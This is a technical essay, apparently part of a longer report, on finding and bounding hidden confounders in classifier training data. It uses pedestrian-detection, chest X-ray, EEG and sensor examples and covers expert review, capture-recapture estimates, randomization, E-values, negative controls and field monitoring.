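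| Labeler | Labeling instructions, disputed images | Dark frames got less attention late in a shift |
| Operator of the finished system | Plans for vehicles and regions | Delivery vans will carry the camera higher up |
| Outsider | Random images sorted by label | Pedestrian images look slightly sharper |

The outsider needs the images sorted by label because a difference between the two classes is hard to see in a shuffled pile. Covering the pedestrians with gray boxes, and putting boxes of the same sizes on the empty images, makes the exercise more informative, because if the outsider can still tell the piles apart, something besides the pedestrians differs between them.

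How the team words its questions probably matters as much as whom it invites. Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) report in *DoWhy* that, among users of an open-source library for causal analysis, domain experts often had trouble deciding which factors to include and how finely to divide them, and some confused correlation with causation. A driver may have no answer to "What are the confounders?" but can easily answer "What was different about the last month of filming?" or "Which cars went out on the days you filmed pedestrians?" Someone else can then work out whether the answer has anything to do with the labels.

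### Separate lists before a meeting

Each reviewer should write a list alone before the group meets. Edwards, John and Stillwell point out in *Research on the Technology of Inference and Decision* that members of a group may care more about reaching agreement than about its quality, and that rank or personality can decide the outcome. They report an experiment that compared five ways for groups to estimate probabilities, one of which allowed no contact between members. Interaction brought the estimates closer together, but it also made them more extreme and less well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities matched reality less well. They concluded that a group loses little, if anything, by combining individual estimates mathematically instead of talking.

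The experiment concerned probabilities, so it supports separate lists only indirectly. Lists are easier to combine than probabilities, since the team can keep every item. Writing them separately also means that a driver commits to "dirty windshields" before hearing a senior engineer confidently blame the weather.

When the reviewers meet, they merge duplicates and ask each other about unfamiliar entries. They should be slow to delete anything. Edwards and colleagues also describe a test in which 120 people placed events in a list ordered by probability. The correlation between the probabilities implied by their placements and the true ones averaged only 0.13. Engineers may judge their own cameras better than those people judged mostly unfamiliar statistics, but a vote on which candidates are likely is still a poor reason to drop one. If the team can record or recover a candidate factor, an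 audit can determine whether it tracks the label.

### Proposing a factor and judging a cue

The review involves two jobs that need different knowledge. To propose a missing factor, a reviewer has to know how the data came about. To judge whether a flagged factor is a legitimate cue, a reviewer has to know what the network should recognize and the conditions in which people will use the network. A dermatologist can explain why age affects the risk of skin cancer but may not know that a clinic in the dataset replaced its camera halfway through.

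Bad proposals also do less harm than bad approvals. A bad proposal wastes an afternoon of auditing, but if a reviewer wrongly accepts a confounder as a legitimate cue, the team stops investigating it and the safety argument includes an expert's opinion that it is harmless. It therefore makes sense to let reviewers propose confounders freely but to be strict about accepting cues as legitimate.

Some cues are hard to judge even with the right knowledge. Pedestrians are associated with crosswalks on real roads as well as in the dataset, so a detector that responds to crosswalks uses a fairly stable association. It may still miss someone who steps out between parked cars, which is when the car needs emergency braking. The reviewer therefore has to ask both whether the association will hold on average and what happens when it fails. The reviewer should also write down a specific reason for each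 approval, such as "age raises the risk of this cancer at every clinic" rather than "age seems fine", so that another expert can dispute it.

### A checklist for surgical AI

Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) turned expert knowledge into a checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*. They used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires individually, receive feedback on the group's answers and then respond again. The panel grew to 92 experts, and between 46% and 70% took part in each of the six rounds. The panel agreed on 18 pitfalls in testing AI on surgical video and on 124 recommended practices, which the researchers print as boxes to tick.

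One of the 18 pitfalls is spurious correlation, which the researchers illustrate with a network meant to detect bleeding. In its training videos, suction devices appear only when a patient is bleeding, so the network learns to recognize the device instead of the blood. It then fails when a surgeon uses suction for another reason, or when a patient bleeds and nobody is using suction.

The checklist has six items for this pitfall. Four concern avoiding or detecting the problem:

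- Use clinical expertise to flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may accompany it because of workflow, equipment or local practice.
- Collect data so that confounders vary across the cases in every class.
- Look for hidden dependencies with correlation analyses, subgroup analyses or audits.
- Change potential confounders in a controlled way and see whether the predictions change.

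The other two tell teams to report how suspected confounders occur together with the labels and to measure how much these confounders affect the model, for instance by testing subgroups separately.

Most of these items help only once someone has a suspected confounder or a metadata field to check. The first can produce a new candidate, but only if the clinicians think of it. A team looking for candidates would get more from the checklist's section on representative data, which lists sources of variation such as surgical technique, lighting, camera angle, hospital type and software versions. A carmaker that adapted this list would almost certainly ask about the firmware when it reached "software versions". Reinke and colleagues also warn that missing metadata can leave confounders undetected, and that studies often don't document how recording equipment compresses or enhances the video.

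The checklist rests mainly on agreement among experts. The study's main experiments tested ways of averaging and reporting results, so they do not show whether a team using the list finds more confounders than one without it. The researchers say the list is not meant to be exhaustive. About 70% of the panel worked in Europe, so many of them may not have thought of a condition common to European operating rooms as something that could vary.

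A company that copies the procedure should leave out the agreement threshold from the final rounds, in which the researchers kept only practices with more than 80% agreement. That threshold is reasonable for general advice, but it would be a mistake for a list of candidate confounders, since the sensor engineer may be the only person who has heard of the update.

Naming a visible factor can be useful even when nobody recorded it during collection. Annotators had marked which frames in a set of surgical videos contained smoke, blood, motion blur and other visual problems. Reinke and colleagues used these marks to break down the results of seven algorithms that outline surgical instruments. Where instruments crossed each other, the median overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not visible in the overall score. Crossed instruments are not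 necessarily a confounder, but annotators could mark a suspected confounder in the same way if they can see it in the image.

### How people judge an incomplete list

Reviewers often receive a list or a fault tree and are asked whether anything is missing. A 1978 experiment, reprinted as *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), suggests that people do this badly.

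The same three psychologists describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six branches for specific categories (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". A second group saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without battery, fuel and other engine problems. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and divided the delays among the branches they could see. The psychologists told all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

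Students with the full tree assigned 7.8% of the delays to "all other problems" and 39% to starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have assigned the sum, 46.8%, to "all other problems", but they assigned only about twice the original 7.8%. They assigned most of that 39% to the branches they were shown, such as batteries and fuel systems.

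The psychologists repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students had been. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, although they too failed to adjust completely. Expertise probably helps, but a panel of experts can still judge a tree nearly complete when half of it is missing.

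A second experiment by Slovic and colleagues may be more worrying for a safety argument. People who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start for any reason. A reviewer with an incomplete list of confounders could similarly underestimate the total danger from confounders, as well as misjudge how much of it the list covers.

The participants had to divide up failures, and nobody asked them to supply the missing branches. Many could surely have named ignition trouble if asked for more causes. This is a reason to ask reviewers for their own lists before showing them a fault tree or checklist. They may stop searching too early once they have seen a tidy diagram with branches for site, sensor, schedule and so on.

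Starting with a blank page does not remove the bias entirely, because people still favor things that are easy to imagine or remember. Slovic and colleagues call this availability. In one of their studies, people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. Reviewers who have read about confounders will likewise tend to name hospital tags, rulers and the weather, which have made good stories. They are less likely to name a change in image sharpening, which has not made a good story.

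A reviewer's confidence also shows little about how complete a list of confounders is. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. An expert's statement that the list is "probably 95% complete" should carry little weight unless there is a record of how accurate such statements have been.

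### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The separate lists offer another way to estimate what is missing. Suppose one reviewer lists 20 factors, a second lists 15, and 10 factors are on both lists:

| | On the second list | Not on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 10 | 10 |
| Not on the first list | 5 | Unknown |

The first reviewer named 10 of the second reviewer's 15 factors, or two-thirds. If the second list is a fair sample of all the factors, the first reviewer probably found about two-thirds of the total as well. That reviewer listed 20, so the total would be 30:

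20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the reviewers named 25 different factors (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves an estimated five that both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Because the lists are so short, chance makes the estimate uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 36 factors in all, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from none to 11. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same factor. If the team decides that "low sun" and "late in the year" are different after all, and separates one more such pair, the overlap falls from 10 to 8. The estimated total then rises to 37.5, and the estimated number that both reviewers missed rises from 5 to 10.5.

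The larger problem is that the calculation assumes independence. The presence of a factor on one list must not make it any more likely to be on the other. Two people with the same training will usually violate this. Suppose there are really 40 factors. Half are familiar from courses and papers, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of naming any one of them. The other half are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, the lists would look like this:

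| Factors | Total | Named by each reviewer | Named by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Obscure | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 13 |

The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The reviewers named 23 different factors, so the estimate suggests that they missed two. They actually missed 17, nearly all of them obscure. Another 50 factors that neither reviewer could think of would not change the lists or the estimate.

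Different backgrounds cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If a sensor engineer and a labeler each list 15 factors and only one coincides, the formula gives 225, mostly because their jobs have so little in common. A mixed group is likely to find the most factors, but its lists are the least suitable for the formula. A team could invite two people from each role and make a separate estimate for each pair. Two sensor engineers would still share blind spots, so each estimate would be closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

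Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read the same document separately. Evaluations have generally found that the estimates are too low, sometimes by a lot, when there are few inspectors. Methods that account for some defects being harder to find than others tend to do better. Software teams can check their estimates more easily, since later testing and use reveal many of the remaining defects. For a dataset, such a check would have to come largely from failures in operation, which allow a related estimate of causes not yet seen.

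The estimate is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If two similar reviewers produce lists that barely overlap, they have probably missed many confounders, and the team should add reviewers. A large overlap may mean that the list is nearly complete, or only that the reviewers had the same training.

### Language models as additional reviewers

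A language model can easily propose candidates, but it helps only if it adds factors that people would have missed. In *CausalChat*, Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, a model now several generations old, for confounders that might explain a link between poor access to healthy food and violent crime. It named socioeconomic status and residential segregation as strong confounders, and four medium ones, such as the availability of public services. These are sensible, but a public-health researcher would probably have started with the same ones. The prompt contained little beyond the field and the two variables, so the model could hardly have named anything specific to one dataset.

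For the surgical checklist, Reinke and colleagues drafted a list of pitfalls, then used newer research tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity to look for pitfalls they had missed. These tools search the internet and write up what they find. Members of the panel checked the tools' suggestions for relevance and correctness. The finished catalog does not mark which entries came from the tools, so it is not evidence that the tools found anything the 92 experts would have missed.

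The 2026 *UNMASK* experiments are better evidence that a model can add something to expert review, because their model read the training examples directly and found patterns that a simpler statistical method missed. But the experiments did not compare the model with human reviewers, so they don't show how much it would add to a good review.

A carmaker should therefore give a model more than a description of the project, such as the release notes, shift logs, repair records and daily counts of pedestrian images. Few people would want to compare two years of shift logs with two years of release notes, but a model could do this and find that the firmware update and the start of pedestrian filming fell in the same month. It could not identify the dirty windshields if nobody had recorded them.

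Including models' lists also makes the overlap estimate less trustworthy. Two runs of the same model share all their training, so if each lists 20 factors and 18 coincide, the estimated total of about 22 mostly reflects what that model tends to list. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when a model was trained on the same published papers an engineer has read. The team can still add a model's list to the combined set of candidates but should leave it out of the calculation.

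The team can measure a model's contribution by counting the new factors confirmed in an audit. Suppose a model proposes 40 factors, 28 of which are already on the human lists. The team recovers values for eight of the other 12, and an audit shows that three of those eight are associated with the label and detectable in the images. The model has then added three confirmed candidates and four that nobody can yet test.

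A fairer comparison would use the records of an old project in which somebody discovered a confounder late. The team would remove all mention of the discovery, give the same records to the model and to people who did not work on the project, and see who names the confounder. The case should come from the company's own files. A model may have read about tanks, rulers and hospital tags many times in training, so naming them would be weak evidence that it can find a firmware update in a log.

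## Limiting unnamed confounders through data collection and sensitivity analysis

A list of candidate confounders can guide tests only of the factors on it. Two older methods can address confounders that nobody has named. Experimenters randomize so that outside factors are not systematically related to the thing they are studying. Epidemiologists use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. Randomization works well for training data wherever a team can apply it, but sensitivity analysis is hard to adapt, although some of the reasoning behind it is useful.

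### Random assignment

In the pedestrian example, the firmware correlated with the label because the team filmed most of its pedestrian scenes late in the project. Tossing a coin before each session (one outing of one car with one crew) would have prevented this. Suppose the carmaker stages its scenes on closed streets with hired walkers. If the coin lands heads, walkers cross the road during that session, and if it lands tails, the road stays empty. The coin toss has no connection to the firmware, the dirt on the windshield, the height of the sun or any factor that nobody has thought of, so these can correlate with the label only by chance.

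On public roads, the team can't control whether a pedestrian appears, but it can randomly assign cars to routes each day so that no camera or firmware version gets most of the busy streets. Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, recommend random sampling even when the collectors only observe, because it varies the factors they cannot control. They also advise changing the collection process if any metadata correlate with the label. This is a good default, although some of those metadata may be legitimate cues.

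Research on brain signals shows how much randomization can matter. In one experiment, volunteers looked at photographs of 40 kinds of object while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). They saw all 50 photographs of each kind in a single block. A network identified the kind of object from the recordings 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. However, EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings from the same few seconds resemble each other whatever is on the screen.

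In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) showed one person 40,000 pictures over ten sessions, with the 40 kinds mixed at random. The best of their five classifiers reached 5.1% accuracy, and the kind of network used in the original experiment reached 2.2%. They also describe another group that recorded its training and test data in separate sessions but showed the pictures in the same order both times. Accuracy was still inflated, and it fell to chance when the two sessions used different orders. A carmaker would be making the same mistake if it collected new test data by repeating its filming plan a year later.

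The problem persists. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which people wrote or imagined letters in blocks. Most of the classifier's errors were between neighbors in the alphabet, such as f and g. Those letters don't look alike, but if the volunteers went through the alphabet in order, they wrote or imagined them close together in time.

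### Counting sessions instead of images

Randomization works by averaging out luck, so it depends on the number of independent coin tosses much more than on the number of images. With four sessions, the coin can produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences of labels. For any two-valued factor that stays the same throughout each session, one of these sequences matches the factor perfectly and another is its exact reverse, which would be just as useful to a network. The chance of perfect alignment is therefore 2/16, or 1/8, however many images each session yields.

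| Sessions | Perfect alignment | Alignment of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 1.2% |
| 40 | about 1 in 550 billion | 0.02% |

The last column counts both directions, so it includes factors that disagree with the label in at least 80% of sessions. With 40 sessions, an association as strong as the one in the firmware example is very unlikely to arise by chance, but a given factor still has about a 27% chance of a 60/40 split or worse. Reducing that chance to roughly 1 in 10,000 takes around 400 sessions.

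Many unlisted factors could also align by chance. If a thousand of them vary independently from session to session, about 12 would reach 80% alignment in a collection of 20 sessions. With 40 sessions, the expected number is 0.2. Most of those factors would leave no trace in an image, but the calculation is still a good reason to prefer many short sessions to a few long ones.

Sessions matter for the error margins too. Reinke and colleagues found in their surgical videos that ignoring how frames belong together can understate the uncertainty of a result. A standard formula gives the number of independent images that a clustered sample is worth:

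effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m the number per session, and ρ the correlation between images from the same session. With 10,000 images, 250 per session and a modest ρ of 0.1, the effective number of images is about 386.

### Paired scenes

Filming both classes in every session is better than tossing a coin to choose one class per session. Ahmed and colleagues did this by putting ten pictures of each kind into every run of 400. Anything that stays constant during a run is then exactly balanced across the classes.

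The tightest control is a pair of takes filmed from the same stopped car, one with a walker crossing the road and one without. Both takes share the firmware, windshield, driver, street and weather. The crew should toss a coin to decide which take comes first. If the empty take always came a minute later, the engine might be warmer or the camera might have adjusted its exposure.

Pairs also show whether a detection disappears along with the pedestrian, without image editing. In medicine, *RoentMod* describes a similar but synthetic approach, in which a model modifies existing chest X-rays to expose shortcuts. Editing is cheaper than filming, but the software may leave its own traces in the images.

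Hired walkers in staged pairs don't behave like the public. They know about the car, and they won't dash out from behind a van. A team would probably want ordinary footage for realism and staged pairs for the parts of training and testing where hidden links matter most.

### What randomization leaves in place

Randomly assigning the target can't separate it from things that always come with it. If every hired walker wears a reflective vest for safety, vests appear exactly when pedestrians do in every session. Disease is harder still, because nobody can randomly assign pneumonia to patients, and sick people get different treatment. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung.

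Randomization also doesn't prevent differences that labelers or export scripts introduce after filming. The team can avoid many of these by shuffling the images before anyone processes them.

Repetition is easier to overlook. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examines studies in which volunteers saw the same pictures several times, so responses to one picture ended up in both the training data and the test data. A network could then learn to recognize individual pictures instead of kinds of object. The paper identifies 16 affected publications and estimates that they overstated accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%. Randomizing the order of the pictures doesn't prevent this. If the carmaker hires twelve walkers, it should keep some of them, and their coats, out of the training data.

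Some factors never vary during collection. If every car has the same lens, the lens can't correlate with the label, so it is not a confounder. The network may still fail with a different lens, and randomizing by coin toss would not have revealed that.

### Test data from other sites

Many teams can't randomize because their data already exist. They can still test on data collected independently, with different equipment, people and schedules. An accidental correlation in one dataset is then less likely to appear in the other. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals.

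*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

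Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network could certainly have identified the hospital, since a similar network recognized NIH images with 99.95% accuracy. The pneumonia network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either of the hospitals it was trained on. The 0.931 was misleading because many of the comparisons behind it paired a sick patient at Mount Sinai with a healthy one at NIH.

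The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two systems:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The gap disappears when the rates are equal across sites. This is good evidence for balancing by site, and the researchers needed only the name of the hospital to do it, not the features that identified the hospital in the images. They later found several of these features, including the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. The Indiana set contained only 39 positive X-rays, so its AUCs are imprecise.

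Balancing data by site does not remove correlations within a site. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network classified images by department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in scanners only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

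Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so every difference between the sources tracked the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. Its AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from other hospitals. They expected a second dataset, with both classes from one region of Spain, to be safer, but the AUC of a detector trained on it fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The positive and negative images still came from separate repositories and different periods. Two of the researchers later advised that every institution in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

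Those studies used older networks, but newer ones are also sensitive to site. These include pathology foundation models, large networks that learn from huge collections of tissue images and that other teams adapt to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that every model it tested strongly encoded the medical center an image came from. Only one model grouped images more by cancer type than by center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the center with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models in the first study. It also describes a later comparison of 20 models, in which correcting both the images and the models' output did not eliminate the drop in performance between centers.

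The independent process can be at the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of X-rays from the same institution, which ran almost a year later than the first. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Confounders that sites share

Testing at a new site can reveal a link only if the link is different there. Suppose the carmaker tests its detector in a second city, where another crew also filmed most of its pedestrians after the same supplier's update. The firmware split is again 80/20, and the detection rate is again 95.2%. The team would get the same wrong answer even though the crew and streets were independent of those in the first city.

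DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this in their X-rays. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently from other patients, so part of the performance at the new hospitals may also have come from a shortcut. Chest tubes are likely to be a shared confounder almost everywhere, because hospitals treat a collapsed lung in much the same way. Zech and colleagues point out that a network relying on such a factor might generalize well and still be of little use, because it would miss newly arrived patients who have no tube yet.

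A team should therefore choose test sites for their differences. One hospital with a different scanner supplier and a different way of sorting patients is more useful than three hospitals that follow the same protocol. The carmaker would benefit most from finding a fleet with a different update schedule.

A drop in performance at a new site doesn't prove confounding either, because the patients there may be harder to diagnose. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compared ordinary tests at outside hospitals with tests on only the outside patients who resembled the original ones, and the two could lead to different conclusions about the same model. DeGrave and colleagues checked some alternative explanations by trying simpler networks and a stricter definition of a positive X-ray, and the performance gap remained.

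### Cornfield's condition and the E-value

Epidemiologists usually can't randomize, so they have long had to argue about factors they did not measure. In the 1950s, some skeptics suggested that an unknown trait might both make people smoke and give them lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if a hidden trait fully explained why smokers had nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had a plausible candidate for such a trait.

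The general condition uses the risk ratio (RR), the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. For a hidden yes-or-no factor to explain an RR of 2 completely, it has to be at least twice as common among the exposed, and it has to at least double the risk itself. Meeting both minimums is not enough, though. If a is the ratio linking the factor to the exposure and b the ratio linking it to the outcome, the largest RR that the factor can produce alone is:

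ab / (a + b − 1)

With a = b = 2 this is only 1.33. Setting a equal to b and solving for an observed RR gives the E-value, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* credits to VanderWeele and Ding:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For an observed risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. To account for the whole association, an unrecorded confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 3.41 with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond what the recorded factors already explain. One of these ratios could be lower if the other were higher. For example, if one were 2.5, the other would have to be at least 6.

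How reassuring 3.41 is depends on the field, so researchers compare it with the ratios for the factors they recorded. If the strongest recorded factor has ratios of about 1.5, a hidden factor at 3.41 would be unusual. But the recorded factors are not a random sample of all factors. In the hip-fracture study, age and sex would have been a badly misleading guide to the hidden factors.

### Why the E-value does not transfer to prediction

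An E-value can understate how vulnerable a detector is to hidden confounders. The pedestrian network reports a pedestrian in 95.2% of the images that contain one and in 2.8% of those that don't, a ratio of 34, which gives an E-value of about 67. An epidemiologist would take this to mean that only an extremely strong hidden factor could be a problem. But firmware B was only four times as common in images with pedestrians as in those without (80% against 20%), and that was enough to lower the detection rate from 95.2% to 80% in a fleet running firmware A.

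The formula is correct, but it doesn't address the safety question, which is whether part of the network's score will disappear when conditions change. An E-value concerns whether a hidden factor could account for an entire association, and nobody doubts that the network detects some pedestrians. A factor much too weak to produce the whole score can still be responsible for part of it.

A near-perfect test score can be a warning sign of confounding, as it was for the COVID-19 detector with an AUC of 0.992. In epidemiology, by contrast, a larger effect is harder to attribute to confounding. Epidemiologists studying smoking also draw conclusions about cause and effect, whereas a network only has to predict the label.

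One part of Cornfield's reasoning still applies. A rule that uses only one factor can't be more accurate than that factor allows. Firmware alone gives the right answer for 80% of the images, while the network is right for 96.2% (the average of 95.2% on pedestrian images and 97.2% on empty ones). Firmware therefore can't be the whole explanation, but we can't tell from these figures how much it does explain.

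### Negative controls

Negative controls, another tool from epidemiology, transfer much better to networks. A negative control repeats the analysis where the real effect is impossible. Any effect that still appears must come from something else, and the researchers don't need to know what it is. For a network, this means testing on inputs that don't contain the target.

*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examines a benchmark for recognizing ten gases in a wind tunnel. Each recording begins 20 seconds before the gas enters, yet a simple classifier identified the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second alone. The sensors drift over weeks, and the original team had measured the gases in batches, so the classifier could use the state of the sensors to tell when a recording was made and therefore which gas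 was used. The published description could be read as saying that the order was random, and the true order was visible only in the file names.

The standard correction, subtracting each sensor's starting value, wasn't enough. With this correction, accuracy was at chance at the start but clearly above chance after five seconds, well before any gas arrived. At least 17 publications had used the data to test gas classifiers.

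In the EEG dispute, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defended the criticized experiments by arguing that the critics' much longer recordings, not the block design, had caused the problem. As a negative control, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, attached the electrodes to ten watermelons. They divided the recordings into 40 blocks and labeled them as if each watermelon had been looking at pictures. A simple network identified the "picture class" 88.8% of the time. This doesn't show how much of the original 82.9% accuracy came from drift, but it shows that drift alone could have been enough.

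When the target occupies a known part of an image, a team can cover that part. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller et al., 2025) trained and tested networks on chest X-rays with a box over the lungs. The AUC was still at least 0.85 for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. Predictions from age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam alone reached only 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks had used more than those three factors. Some fluid may have been visible outside the box, but that explanation is less convincing for pneumonia, which is in the lungs.

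The same study shows how a negative control can miss a confounder. Covering the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, in photographs of the eye reduced the networks to roughly chance, which suggested that the rest of the image held no confounders. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two classes, a network trained on discs alone separated the classes perfectly. The networks were sensitive to the size of the region, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma, and the control missed this because covering the disc removed that clue along with the real ones.

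As with an audit, a positive result shows that a shortcut is available, not that a network trained on whole images uses it.

### A bound on the lost accuracy

A simple calculation can replace the E-value. In a test set with equal numbers of both classes, r is the share of cases that the network gets right only because of the factor, meaning that changing the factor would make the answer wrong. If the link between factor and label vanishes, the factor will indicate the right class about half the time, so accuracy falls by up to r/2. If the link reverses, the factor indicates the wrong class in all of these cases, so accuracy falls by up to r. With an accuracy of 96% and an r of 10%, accuracy could fall to 91% if the link vanishes or 86% if it reverses.

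The firmware example can serve as a check. The network is 99% accurate on the 80% of images where the firmware agrees with the label, and 85% accurate on the other 20%. If the images are otherwise alike, r is 0.8 × (99% − 85%) = 11.2%. If the link between firmware and label vanished, the bound on the loss would therefore be 5.6 points. The actual loss would be 4.2 points, because the network would now correctly classify some images that it used to get wrong because of the firmware. If the firmware disagreed with the label in every image, accuracy would fall to 85%, a loss of 11.2 points, which equals r.

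Nobody can calculate r this way for an unnamed factor, but the team can calculate how large r could be before the network misses its requirement. If the requirement is 93% accuracy and the network scores 96.2%, the margin is 3.2 points. The network will still meet the requirement after a reversal if r is no more than 3.2%, and after the link vanishes if r is no more than 6.4%. The reversal bound also covers several hidden factors at once, provided that r includes every case that some combination of them could spoil. Reviewers can then debate whether r is likely to stay within 3.2%, which is more productive than debating whether confounders exist.

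Randomized or paired test data can help settle that argument. If the network loses 4.2 points on test scenes where a coin flip decided the label, and nothing else has changed, r must be at least 8.4%. Finding no measurable loss is weaker evidence, because a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed in a few hundred independent images and would already mean that r is at least 2%.

Overall accuracy can also hide a concentration of errors in images with pedestrians. In a fleet running only firmware A, accuracy on balanced data would drop by 6.7 points, within the bound of 11.2, but the detection rate would drop by 15.2 points. For emergency braking, the team should therefore calculate r separately for the images that contain pedestrians. For those images, r is 0.8 × (99% − 80%) = 15.2%, which equals the drop in that fleet's detection rate.

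## What monitoring in operation can bound

Before release, the carmaker can only argue about how much of its detector's accuracy depends on a factor nobody has identified. Once the cars are on the road, it can count failures. As long as somebody notices the failures, the carmaker can use the counts to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate and roughly estimate how many causes remain undiscovered.

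### From a logged failure to a metadata field

Suppose half the cars on the road run firmware A and half run firmware B, and pedestrians are equally common in front of both. In 2,000 encounters, 1,000 with each version, the network misses 200 pedestrians in firmware A cars (20%) and 10 in firmware B cars (1%).

To find the cause, the cars have to log a random sample of uneventful driving as well as those 210 misses, with the same fields for both. About 95% of the misses come from firmware A, which would be unremarkable if firmware A also accounted for 95% of the encounters. The fields should include facts that are easy to record and that nobody yet suspects of causing misses, such as software versions, camera serial numbers and calibration dates.

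After someone notices a failure, engineers have to trace it to a factor. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It starts from a causal network of the conditions experts expect to matter, such as occlusion and reflections. A statistical test then flags any scene with more rare outcomes than the network predicts. At a 5% significance level, for example, a scene with 40 objects should contain about two such outcomes, so the test would flag a scene with three.

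The experts look at each flagged scene and either attribute it to chance or name a condition that the network lacks. One flagged scene in the study showed cars loaded on a trailer. The team must label any new condition throughout the data, add it to the network and repeat the test. If the test now flags fewer scenes, the team keeps the condition. To check for confounding, Adee and colleagues test whether the condition affects both the misses and one of their supposed causes. Dense traffic, for example, could affect both misses and occlusion.

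In the pedestrian example, the clue has to come from the log, because nobody would recognize a firmware version by looking at a scene. Once the engineers compare miss rates by version, they can make firmware a required field, recover its values for the original 10,000 images if the update records survive, and run the audit. The audit measures the 0.28 bits of utility that were already present in the original data. The team then has to correct the data or the network and revise the safety argument, which had relied on an incomplete list of factors. It should also find out why nobody recorded the firmware, because updates to other parts may have gone unrecorded for the same reason.

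Something close to this happened in breast screening. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI system began recalling about four times as many women for further tests after a software upgrade. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images by an amount people could hardly see. The recall rate returned to normal after the operators adjusted the system's threshold.

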